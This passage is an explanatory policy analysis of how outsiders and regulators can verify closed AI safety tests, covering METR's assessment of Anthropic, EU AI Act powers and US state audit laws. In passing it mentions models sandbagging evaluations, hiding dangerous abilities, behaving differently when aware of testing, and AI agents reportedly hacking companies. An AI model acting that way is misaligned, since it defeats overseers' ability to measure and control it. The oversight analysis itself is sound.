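A card like this helps readers see where trust is necessary, but neither the card nor access alone supplies the missing evidence. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) quotes Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI platform Hugging Face, as saying that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests also matter. Outsiders cannot repeat the redacted parts of METR's analysis, but a second evaluator could if Anthropic gave it the same files. Agreement between the two evaluators would make METR's judgement easier to trust, though it would not reveal errors in the files themselves.

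### Whether METR is independent enough

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, whom the banks cannot dismiss for writing an unwelcome report. Gyges (2026) replies in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR cannot play this role because it has too few staff, it has close ties to the company, and Anthropic can take away any authority it has.

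METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that under the rules for accountants, METR would probably have to withdraw from reviewing Anthropic. An accountant who has lived with or dated someone at the company under audit would usually have a conflict of interest. According to Bot Mutiny, one member of METR's team discussed a job with Anthropic and received an offer during the acceleration assessment. The team member declined the offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the work.

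METR's record gives some reason to trust it despite these ties. In its May review, METR said publicly that an Anthropic report did not support its own conclusion, which Anthropic is unlikely to have welcomed. The November estimate is weaker evidence of independence, because a finding of rapid progress supported Amodei's call for a slowdown and may also have appealed to investors shortly before Anthropic sold shares.

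Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR largely meets the financial condition because it lives on donations and secured about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. It does accept free tokens from AI companies to run their models, and says it uses these tokens for evaluations, research and engineering. Bot Mutiny reports that in this assessment the tokens were used mostly for data analysis.

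An evaluator finds it much harder to stay operationally independent when it works inside the company it is evaluating. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic gave six METR employees equipment, office space and access to its internal tools, but kept the power to require some redactions. If Anthropic had withdrawn that access, METR could still have criticised published reports, but it could not have carried out the November assessment.

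Several safeguards could weaken this dependence. METR could bar staff from working on a company's assessment while they are discussing a job there, and for some time afterwards. A developer could sign a contract that guarantees access for a fixed period, so it could not end a review because of bad findings. The developer could also let an independent arbiter decide disputes over redactions, after seeing the evidence and the reasons for removing it. But few people understand the evidence well enough to act as arbiters, and many of them have worked for AI companies or have friends who do.

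Using several evaluators would make it harder for a company to silence criticism by excluding one of them. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. But a company that chooses all its evaluators can still favour lenient ones, and evaluators that hope for future access may not want to be the harshest. One US state has now enacted a law requiring audits. Such a law means a company must have an auditor, but does not by itself stop it from choosing a friendly one.

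## What the EU AI Act lets a regulator see and test

METR saw Anthropic's internal evidence because Anthropic agreed to show it. The EU AI Act gives a regulator, the European Commission's AI Office, a legal right to such evidence. Since 2 August 2026, the office has been able to demand a company's records, run its own tests on the company's model and fine the company for refusing.

### Which models the Act covers

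The duty to test for large-scale dangers applies to general-purpose AI models, which can do many different kinds of task, if they pose systemic risk. A model poses systemic risk if its abilities rival those of the most advanced models and could cause widespread harm in the EU. The Act presumes this of any general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token, so a model with 100 billion parameters would pass this threshold after about 17 trillion tokens. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, for instance because many businesses use it.

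The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release, so it is unclear how far the AI Office's powers extend to unreleased models, such as those in METR's study.

### What is binding and what is voluntary

Article 55 of the Act requires a company to evaluate its model with up-to-date methods, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft. It does not specify how many tests the company must run or what the company must show the regulator.

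Those details are in a voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025, mainly in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. A company that does not sign the Code still has the binding duties and must show in some other way that it meets them. The AI Office can still find that a company that signed has broken the Act. According to the *Overview of the Code of Practice*, companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

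### How a biology test reaches the regulator

Suppose a company that has signed the Code is about to release a model and has 300 secret virology questions to test it with. Every signatory must assess four risks, one of which covers biological weapons. The others are cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation and loss of human control over the model. The company must have defined measurable levels of risk beforehand, including at least one that the model has not reached.

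The company's testers must try at least as hard to draw out harmful abilities as the likely attackers would, and must guard against a model that deliberately does badly on the tests. They must also use open-ended tests to look for unexpected behaviour, so the 300 questions alone would not be enough. The Code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

The company then sends the AI Office a Model Report. It has to include every result relevant to the risk and explain what the tasks were, how the testers ran and scored them, and how the model's scores compare with people's. It must also include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the AI Office asks.

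Five samples can expose a very bad test if the reviewer recognises the errors. If 42% of the questions were faulty, as in FrontierMath, there would be a 93% chance that at least one of the five was faulty. But if the reviewer recognised only one error in eight, the chance of spotting a faulty question would be about 24%. If 5% of the questions were faulty, all five samples would probably be sound. The samples need not include the answer key, so the AI Office would have to request it or find a virologist to work out the answers.

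Secret tests owned by an outside evaluator create another difficulty. The Code forbids the company from storing or analysing the inputs and outputs of these tests without the evaluator's permission, yet it requires samples from each relevant evaluation. The evaluator could solve this by sending samples directly to the AI Office, but the Code does not mention that option.

The AI Office and the public receive very different versions of the report:

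| Subject | What the AI Office receives | What the public receives |
|---|---|---|
| Results | Everything relevant to the risk | A high-level description |
| Methods and scoring | A description for each evaluation | Nothing specific |
| Test items | At least five random samples per evaluation | None |
| Permitted removals | Only what national security law requires | Details that would weaken safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information |
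| Timing | By the day of release, with some exceptions | No set deadline |

Under the exceptions, a company that the AI Office believes is acting in good faith may send the full report up to 15 business days late. In the meantime, it must provide an interim report explaining why it considers the risk acceptable, but that report does not have to contain the full test results. People could therefore be using a model for three weeks before the regulator sees how it scored.

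A signatory must publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, and it does not have to state what it removed. METR, by contrast, was able to tell readers that most of the best evidence was missing from its report on Anthropic.

### When a company can do without an outside evaluator

Signatories must also have independent external evaluators test the model, with two exceptions. The first is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an older one that was on the market before the Code or whose risks the company has already found acceptable. Apart from minor differences, the new model must score no higher than the older one on quick benchmarks of general and dangerous abilities. The company must also not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause harm, or know of any other change that would materially increase the risk.

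This saves repeated work on minor updates, but a model that deliberately scored low on benchmarks could escape the outside testing most likely to expose it. The Code's instruction to allow a wide margin for measurement error would help only if companies suspected the scores.

The second exception is for a company that searches early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and finds nobody qualified. It may then release the model without outside testing, but it must account for the extra uncertainty when judging the risk. Under either exception, the company must justify its decision to the AI Office.

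An external evaluator must be financially, operationally and managerially independent of the company, and must have relevant expertise and good security. The company chooses the evaluator but must explain its choice. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, the AI Office is developing a system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence, and discussed it with experts from 19 organisations in July 2026. Such scores would make it harder for a company to justify choosing a weak or friendly evaluator.

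Outside evaluators also have some protection after a model's release. Signatories must give a suitable number of them free access, including to a version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories may use the evaluators' results to assess and reduce risk, but may not train on their questions without permission. As with ARC Prize's agreements, an outsider would struggle to tell whether a company had done so. Signatories also may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally may not delay publication by more than 30 business days.

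### How the Commission can test a model itself

Article 92 of the AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a model to check whether a company is obeying the Act when the information it has already requested is insufficient. The Office may also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, in particular after a formal alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. Before any evaluation, it must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. It may also hold a "structured dialogue" with the company about its internal tests and safeguards.

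The Commission adopted detailed rules on 20 July 2026 in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which took effect on 10 August. These let the Commission demand access to a model's weights, its source code and the machines that run it. This access can match or exceed what the company's own employees have, as long as it suits the purpose of the evaluation. The Commission can also make the company switch off any logging that would record the Commission's tests.

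These powers could give the Commission the unencrypted weights of a leading proprietary model for a secret test. Trask and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had received such weights for this purpose. The rules do not specify whether the weights may leave the company's premises. If the Commission tested the model on the company's machines, it would have to check that logging was really off.

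The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing, either from the scientific panel or from a standing list. When judging their independence, it must consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources, as well as contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. None of these automatically disqualifies an expert. Experts must declare their interests, and the company can object to an appointment.

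Officials and experts have a legal duty to protect business secrets. If a company refuses access or breaks its other duties, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it finds preliminary evidence of a violation and a risk of serious damage.

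A test could be hard to keep secret if the Commission relied on it to justify a fine, because the company would have a right to see the evidence. The company would receive the documents mentioned in the Commission's preliminary findings, with confidential passages blacked out. Outside lawyers and technical experts hired by the company could normally read the full file but not pass on its contents. However, the Commission can withhold its internal documents, and the rules do not specify whether these include test questions. If test questions are not internal documents, the outside experts could check the answer key for errors without the company seeing the questions.

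The same rules let the Commission settle disputes over redactions. It can make a company justify each claim of confidentiality and describe each passage it has blacked out, and can overrule the company after giving it time to object. METR had no such arbiter when Anthropic removed evidence from its report. But this procedure applies to documents in cases that may lead to a fine, and neither Article 92 nor the implementing rules require the Commission to publish evaluation results.

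### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies in the EU, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that companies whose models pose systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. These requests could be a step towards an evaluation, since insufficient information from a company is one ground for testing its model.

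In September, a Commission spokesman described the Act's strongest measures: "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reported that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents had hacked other companies. Lawyers disagreed about whether the Act applied. The Commission was still questioning the two companies about safety incidents in late November, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

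An investigation can consist entirely of questions and documents. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have announced any model evaluation under Article 92, so nobody yet knows how much access it will demand or how companies will respond.

### Which of the four claims the AI Office could check

The AI Office's powers would help most in checking that the evaluator ran the test as described on the right model. The office could rerun the test and compare the hash of the tested model with that of the model serving customers. AVERI could not compare hashes in the Google pilot, and METR could neither rerun the test nor compare hashes for Anthropic's unreleased models.

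| Claim | What the AI Office could do | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| The test ran as described | Inspect records, rerun the test and compare model versions | It needs engineers who can work with the company's systems |
| The items and answers are correct | Request more samples and have experts solve them | An outside evaluator may own the questions |
| The test measures what its owner says | Test the same ability in other ways and study the model's internal activity | It needs tests of its own |
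| The scores predict something outside the test | Compare past assessments with incidents and laboratory trials | Few suitable outcomes exist |

Article 92 gives the AI Office access to a company's model, but not to a test owned by an outside evaluator. If SecureBio declined to share its virology questions, for example, the AI Office could not use Article 92 to obtain them.

The Code does little to establish whether scores predict real harm. It requires "external validity", meaning that results should be a reasonable guide to behaviour outside the test, but a company may show this by documenting how the test differs from real use. Documenting those differences does not measure how much they affect the results. The Code lists trials like the one with 153 novices as a possible method but does not require them.

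A more promising provision requires companies to leave a safety margin that reflects, among other things, the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". The AI Office could use this provision to ask for forecasts and score them later. If ten companies made one checkable forecast about each of the four risks every six months, the office would receive 80 forecasts a year. It would have the 120 needed in the earlier example of predictive skill after a year and a half, but would need longer if the forecasts were closely related. The forecasts would have to concern harmless outcomes, such as success at a laboratory task.

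Incident reports could provide other outcomes to check companies' assessments against. Signatories must report a serious incident within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. But a Commission spokesman confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI filed no formal report on a security incident known as RubyGems (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). Euractiv notes that the Act is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before a company has to report it. If companies report only some incidents, their assessments will look more accurate than they are.

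### Whether the AI Office has enough staff and tests

In July 2025, the independent experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter doubted that the AI Office had enough staff. They praised its technical staff but wanted the safety unit to grow to 100 people and the whole team implementing the Act to 200. They wrote that nobody at the office had the job of following developments at the leading companies. They also urged the Commission to hire faster and pay more, as the UK's AI Security Institute does.

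That assessment is almost a year and a half old. The AI Office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser for model testing, and it can bring in outside experts for particular evaluations. This may be enough for an occasional investigation, but several companies release new models every few months, and a thorough check of one model can take months, as METR's eleven-week check did.

The AI Office also needs questions that the company has not seen, and the Act does not provide any. The Office could commission a private test set, borrow one from another government's institute, or hire experts who bring their own. It would then have to find the errors in its secret test, as Epoch AI did with FrontierMath.

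### Objections from companies and evaluators

*AI Regulation Draws Fire From EU AI Act Rules* (Mills, 2026) reports that developers object to the cost of the required tests and fear for their intellectual property. Some have also argued that regular reports, due whether or not the risk has changed, take safety engineers away from more useful work. The Code partly addresses this objection. Companies must normally update the report on their most capable models every six months, but not if the model's abilities and behaviour are unchanged or a more capable one will replace it within a month. Small companies can send less detailed reports.

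The experts who led the drafting assumed that only the companies with the most advanced models, about five to 15 of them, would have these duties. But they warned that hundreds of models could pass the 10²⁵ threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to update it. Without a change, the objection about cost will become stronger as more ordinary models pass the threshold. The AI Office would also have more reports to read.

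The objection about trade secrets is harder to answer. The law firm CMS pointed out how broad the access powers were when the implementing rules were still a draft. The Commission replies that it may demand only appropriate access, and that its officials and experts must keep what they learn confidential. It must also assess experts' security before appointing them. These duties discourage deliberate leaks, but fining or dismissing someone after model weights are stolen does not make the weights secret again.

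An enclave could reduce this risk by letting the Commission test a model without holding a readable copy of it. The Code lists such hardware as a way to protect unreleased weights during use. The Commission would need to verify the chip makers' signatures itself, which AVERI did not do in the Google pilot.

Charnock and colleagues, who proposed the three access levels discussed earlier, write that outside evaluators often get limited access, little information and too little time. They criticise the Code for requiring "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice. An evaluator who sees only a model's outputs cannot easily tell whether the model lacks a dangerous ability or is hiding it. Access to the model's internal activity can help. Anthropic, for example, has used such access to look for signs that awareness of being tested had changed a model's behaviour.

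The Code is more specific than this criticism suggests. Its list of what evaluators should receive includes the model's internal activity, its written reasoning and a version with few safeguards. But it adds "as appropriate", and the company is the first to decide what is appropriate. Companies can reply that deeper access increases the risk of theft, which the Code tells them to consider. That risk is a good reason to control where and how an evaluator works, but a weaker reason to stop a qualified evaluator from studying the model on the company's own secure machines.

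The AI Office has started examining this kind of arrangement. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, from 27 November 2026, announces an online workshop in January 2027 on embedded evaluations, in which outsiders work inside a company with access similar to its employees'. The call asks what evaluators should be free to publish, on what grounds a company might redact or delay their findings, and whether a report should indicate whether the missing material affects its conclusions.

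## What California, New York and Illinois require to be published or audited

California, New York and Illinois require AI companies to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, and from 2028 Illinois will also require yearly outside audits. The auditors must check whether a company followed the rules, including those it wrote for itself, but the law does not clearly require them to check whether the company's tests work. None of the three states' laws gives a regulator the power to test a company's model, whereas the EU's AI Office can do so and can also demand the company's records.

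### Which companies and dangers the laws cover

All three laws apply to developers of "frontier models", general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold. Most duties apply only to large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

Where a developer is based does not matter as long as people in one of the three states can use its models, the law firm Crowell & Moring explains in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Only a handful of models exceed the threshold so far, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

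A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model could do this by helping someone make a weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or by escaping control. Information that people could find in a similar form without an AI model does not count. A biology test is therefore relevant only if the model provides more than a web search would.

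### What California requires companies to disclose

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties are in the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. A large developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" explaining how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework covers ten subjects, including how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, assesses models against them, and uses outside evaluators. If the developer makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

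Developers must also publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. Smaller developers only have to give basic facts, such as the model's intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and the results, and say how involved outside evaluators were.

Companies often use a model internally before they release it, so large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The public records law does not cover these summaries, according to the digest at the start of *CA SB53*.

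| Material | Who receives it | What it could reveal about a closed test |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | The public | Which abilities the company tests for and how it sets its thresholds |
| Transparency report | The public | A summary of the results and of outside evaluators' involvement |
| Summary on internal use | The Office of Emergency Services | Whatever the company includes |
| Text removed from published documents | Nobody, but the company must keep it for five years | Possibly scores or methods, if an investigator obtains it |
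| An employee's disclosure | Certain officials and colleagues | Potentially anything, including a faulty answer key |

A California Assembly committee analysis from September 2025 notes that the bill sets no specific standards for the published documents. A company could probably comply by writing that it gave the model some private virology questions, that an outside evaluator helped, and that the model stayed below the danger threshold. Readers would not learn how many questions there were, what the model scored or whether anyone had checked the answers. In the EU, a company that signs the Code of Practice must at least send the regulator five random samples from each relevant evaluation.

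Companies can disclose more than this without weakening a test. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, for example, describes what the secret Virology Capabilities Test leaves out, which part of it the model took and how experts scored on that part. SB 53 does not specifically require companies to disclose any of these details. Even with them, readers cannot tell whether the answer key is right.

### What companies may leave out

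A company may redact a published document to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing what it removed, and keep the unredacted version for five years. This is stricter than the EU Code, which lets a company publish a summary without saying what it left out.

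But the rule covers only redactions. A company that leaves its test questions out of a report has nothing to redact, so it does not have to mention the omission. The duty to keep records also appears to cover only the redacted text, so a company could delete the test set and the model's answers without breaking this rule. Nobody could then recheck the score.

SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. This should deter a company from inventing a score, but is less useful against a vague summary. A prosecutor would struggle, for example, to prove that Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2" was unlawful, since it was literally true.

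California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* caps penalties at $1 million per violation and allows only the state's Attorney General to sue. For the smallest company that counts as a large developer, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. The advocacy group ARI argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that without outside verification, the state may enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases.

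A company can also be fined for breaking its own framework, which makes its promises enforceable but gives it a reason to promise little. A promise of "appropriate testing" is much harder to break than a promise to have three virologists check every answer.

### What an employee may report

Employees can see the questions, the answer key and the logs, so they may be the most likely to expose a bad test. SB 53 protects some of them from retaliation. The text reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack covers disclosures to the Attorney General, to federal authorities, and to managers or certain colleagues who can act on the problem. It does not mention disclosures to journalists or the public.

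*Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by the legal research organisation LawAI, describes two levels of protection. Any employee can report a violation of the law, but only "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious safety incidents, can report a catastrophic danger that involves no violation. LawAI considers it unclear who counts as a covered employee.

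Suppose an engineer discovers that many answers in a biology test are wrong. If the company knows this and still publishes the score as sound evidence, the engineer can probably report a misleading statement. If the company made an honest mistake, there may be no violation. In that case, the engineer would have to be a covered employee with reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger". This could be hard to show, because a faulty test does not prove that the model is dangerous. An outside virologist who wrote questions for the company might have no protection, because the law refers to employees.

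### What New York does differently

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and copies most of SB 53. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the amended text, requires a framework to describe the company's methods "in detail", a phrase that SB 53 does not use. Companies must report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, whereas California generally allows 15 days. Penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations. Large developers must also register with a new office in the Department of Financial Services and pay its costs. Unlike SB 53, the Act has no whistleblower section of its own.

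The new office can write rules, including rules that require companies to report and publish more. This power could matter more for closed tests than anything in the Act itself. For instance, the office could require companies to publish the number of questions, the score that counts as dangerous and the share of answers that independent experts had checked. It could base the rule on STREAM, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests. But the power concerns information, so the office probably could not use it to run tests on a model.

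### Who audits under the Illinois law, and what they see

Neither California nor New York requires an independent audit of a company's compliance, as the law firm Cooley (2026) notes. SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required annual outside audits. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists this requirement among the controversial provisions missing from the bill's successor, SB 53. According to a July 2025 California Assembly analysis, a draft of SB 53 would also have introduced compliance audits, starting in 2030 to give an auditing industry time to develop.

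Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. The developer chooses the auditor and may pay it, but the payment cannot depend on the result, and neither party may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor does not need a licence, but it must have demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could therefore qualify if it had worked with such experts.

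The Act refers to "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but standards for auditing AI risk assessments are still at an early stage. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four assurance levels, which are one attempt to create such standards.

An auditor can see all materials "reasonably necessary" for its work, including the originals of redacted documents. The company may require the auditor to work on site and may forbid it to take notes or copies. These limits are understandable for questions about viruses, but they make errors harder to find. An auditor that cannot take a question away has to bring a virologist to the building, and without notes the virologist would have trouble documenting a disputed answer. The company could also argue that an auditor does not need the questions to check compliance.

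The auditor's report must describe any material failures to comply, the company's internal controls, the audit's methods and the kind of information the auditor reviewed. It must also disclose conflicts of interest, which would probably include a job offer like the one a METR team member received during the Anthropic assessment. The company has 30 days to publish a summary and a copy of the report, which the company redacts itself. The Act does not give the auditor a right like METR's to tell readers how much the missing evidence mattered.

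State officials can ask for access to the report, but the company may redact their copy too. Another part of the Act keeps any unredacted copy held by the state out of public records, which suggests that lawmakers expected officials to sometimes obtain one, perhaps through an investigation.

### Whether the auditor must judge the tests

Illinois requires an audit "of compliance with the requirements of this Section". Those requirements include following the company's own framework, publishing reports and not making misleading statements. The section does not require that a test measure what the company says it measures, or that its scores predict anything.

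Auditors could still examine validity indirectly. If a framework promises that experts will check the answers, the auditor has to find out whether they did. If the company publishes a score it knows is meaningless, the auditor could report a misleading statement. The Act also lets companies comply through an equivalent federal law, if that law requires audits of the company's "assessment of catastrophic risks". An auditor could cite this phrase to support a broader reading, but the plainer text would support a company that wanted a narrow audit.

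A hypothetical company states in its framework that it will give every new model 300 secret virology questions before release and add safeguards if the model scores 60% or more. A new model scores 46%, and the company releases it without the safeguards. The company passes its audit because the auditor confirms that it tested the right model on all 300 questions, calculated the score correctly and summarised it honestly.

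Now suppose that 126 of the questions have wrong answers in the key, the same 42% error rate as in FrontierMath. A model could then get credit for a correct answer on only 174 questions. A model that knows the correct answer to 80% of the questions would get about 139 marks, or 46%, and even a perfect model would score only 58%. The company would therefore never have to add its safeguards for a model that answered correctly, however dangerous it was.

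| What someone could check | Compliance audit | Audit of validity |
|---|---|---|
| The company tested the right model | Yes | Yes |
| The company followed its 60% rule | Yes | Yes |
| The answers in the key are right | Only if the framework promises a check | Yes |
| 60% is a sensible threshold | No | Yes |
| Scores predict what people can do with the model | No | Yes, if there are data on outcomes |

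The compliance audit is still useful because it would catch a company that skipped the test, tested an older model or reported only the most convenient of several scores. A company could make the audit much stronger by promising in its framework to let the auditor choose 59 questions at random for independent experts to solve. The auditor would then have to examine the test's validity to check compliance.

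In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed one law that sets standards for "independent verification organizations" and another that creates a registry of evaluators, as Johnson (2026) reports in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. He also asked a group of experts to recommend whether evaluators should work inside the leading companies and whether the state should define an adequate audit. A California bill, the Assure Act, would place outside auditors in major AI companies, according to Washenko (2026) in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*.

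### Whether disclosure produces evidence anyone can use

SB 53 grew out of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which recommended a "trust but verify" approach. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, assessed the law in *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, November 2026). *Trust but Verify* calls the law a critical first step, but says that California needs a stronger system for evaluating models and must make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents. It also says that how well the law works will depend on early choices, including how detailed companies' frameworks are. Some contributors have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI and the California office that receives companies' summaries, though they worked on the assessment before moving.

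Carnegie argues for starting with disclosure mainly because lawmakers who act before they understand the risks may lock in bad rules, but if they wait, the harm may come first. Disclosure produces evidence for later laws while letting companies change their methods. The history of AI tests supports this argument. If a 2024 law had required a good score on SWE-bench Verified, it would have tied companies to a test that OpenAI abandoned in 2026. There may also be too few qualified evaluators for anything more ambitious than disclosure. The Council on Foreign Relations writes in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that no institution, public or private, has evaluated frontier models at scale.

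A published framework also lets outsiders see when a company changes its rules. If a company raised its danger threshold from 60% to 80% shortly before releasing a model that scored 70%, it would have to explain why. Outsiders would notice this change only if the framework stated the threshold as a number.

It is less certain whether the documents will be useful. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines laws that make companies describe their training data, and identifies three ways they fail. The laws may require the wrong information for their purpose, nobody may check whether the information is accurate, and publication may not change what companies or readers do. The paper also cites earlier research finding that most people neither understand nor benefit from the mass of information that disclosure laws produce.

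The study does not cover SB 53, but the first two problems clearly apply to it. A summary of results lacks the information an expert would need to judge a secret test, and California requires no outside check. The third problem may be less serious, because the main readers of a risk report are researchers, journalists and officials, who can handle technical detail if the company provides it. Illinois requires the summaries to be machine-readable, which will make them easier to compare, but only on the scores that companies include.

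Shen and colleagues describe another disclosure that would help with closed tests, in which a developer answers yes or no when asked whether a particular document is in its training data. An evaluator could use this to look for contamination, but would have to hide its questions from the developer, perhaps with a secure enclave.

Adding auditors may not solve these problems. In *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a non-profit, warns that a badly designed system could miss the most important risks or protect AI companies more than the public. It cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. In *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026*, CDT adds that outside assessors can reduce conflicts of interest, but that building evaluations that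 measure what assessors intend remains "notoriously difficult". The hypothetical company above could show its clean audit to customers and courts, and would look safer than a company that had found and disclosed the errors in its own test.

### Who would test models under the federal proposals

The US government has an evaluator, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. But Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* argues that companies still control much of the data and computing power that an outside auditor needs. Crowell & Moring notes that an executive order has also set up a voluntary system for frontier models.

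Three proposals in Congress would go further, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). The proposals, none of which is law, would all create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They would leave stronger state laws in place, so the Illinois audits could continue.

Three federal proposals differ in how closely the government would be involved. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, so the regulator would need enough evidence to decide. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies. These evaluators could probably see confidential results before the company summarised or redacted them, which state officials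 in California and Illinois normally cannot do.

*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, October 2026) describes a draft bill that Anthropic has circulated. Under the draft, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Without licensing, more evaluators could start work quickly, but someone would still have to decide which were competent. If the AI companies decided, they could choose lenient ones.

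The Council on Foreign Relations would give the testing to institutions with a record of serving the public interest. It suggests pairing RAND, which can do classified research, with a civil-liberties group such as CDT. RAND's staff could examine questions too dangerous to publish, but the two organisations would first have to build the capacity to test every leading model.
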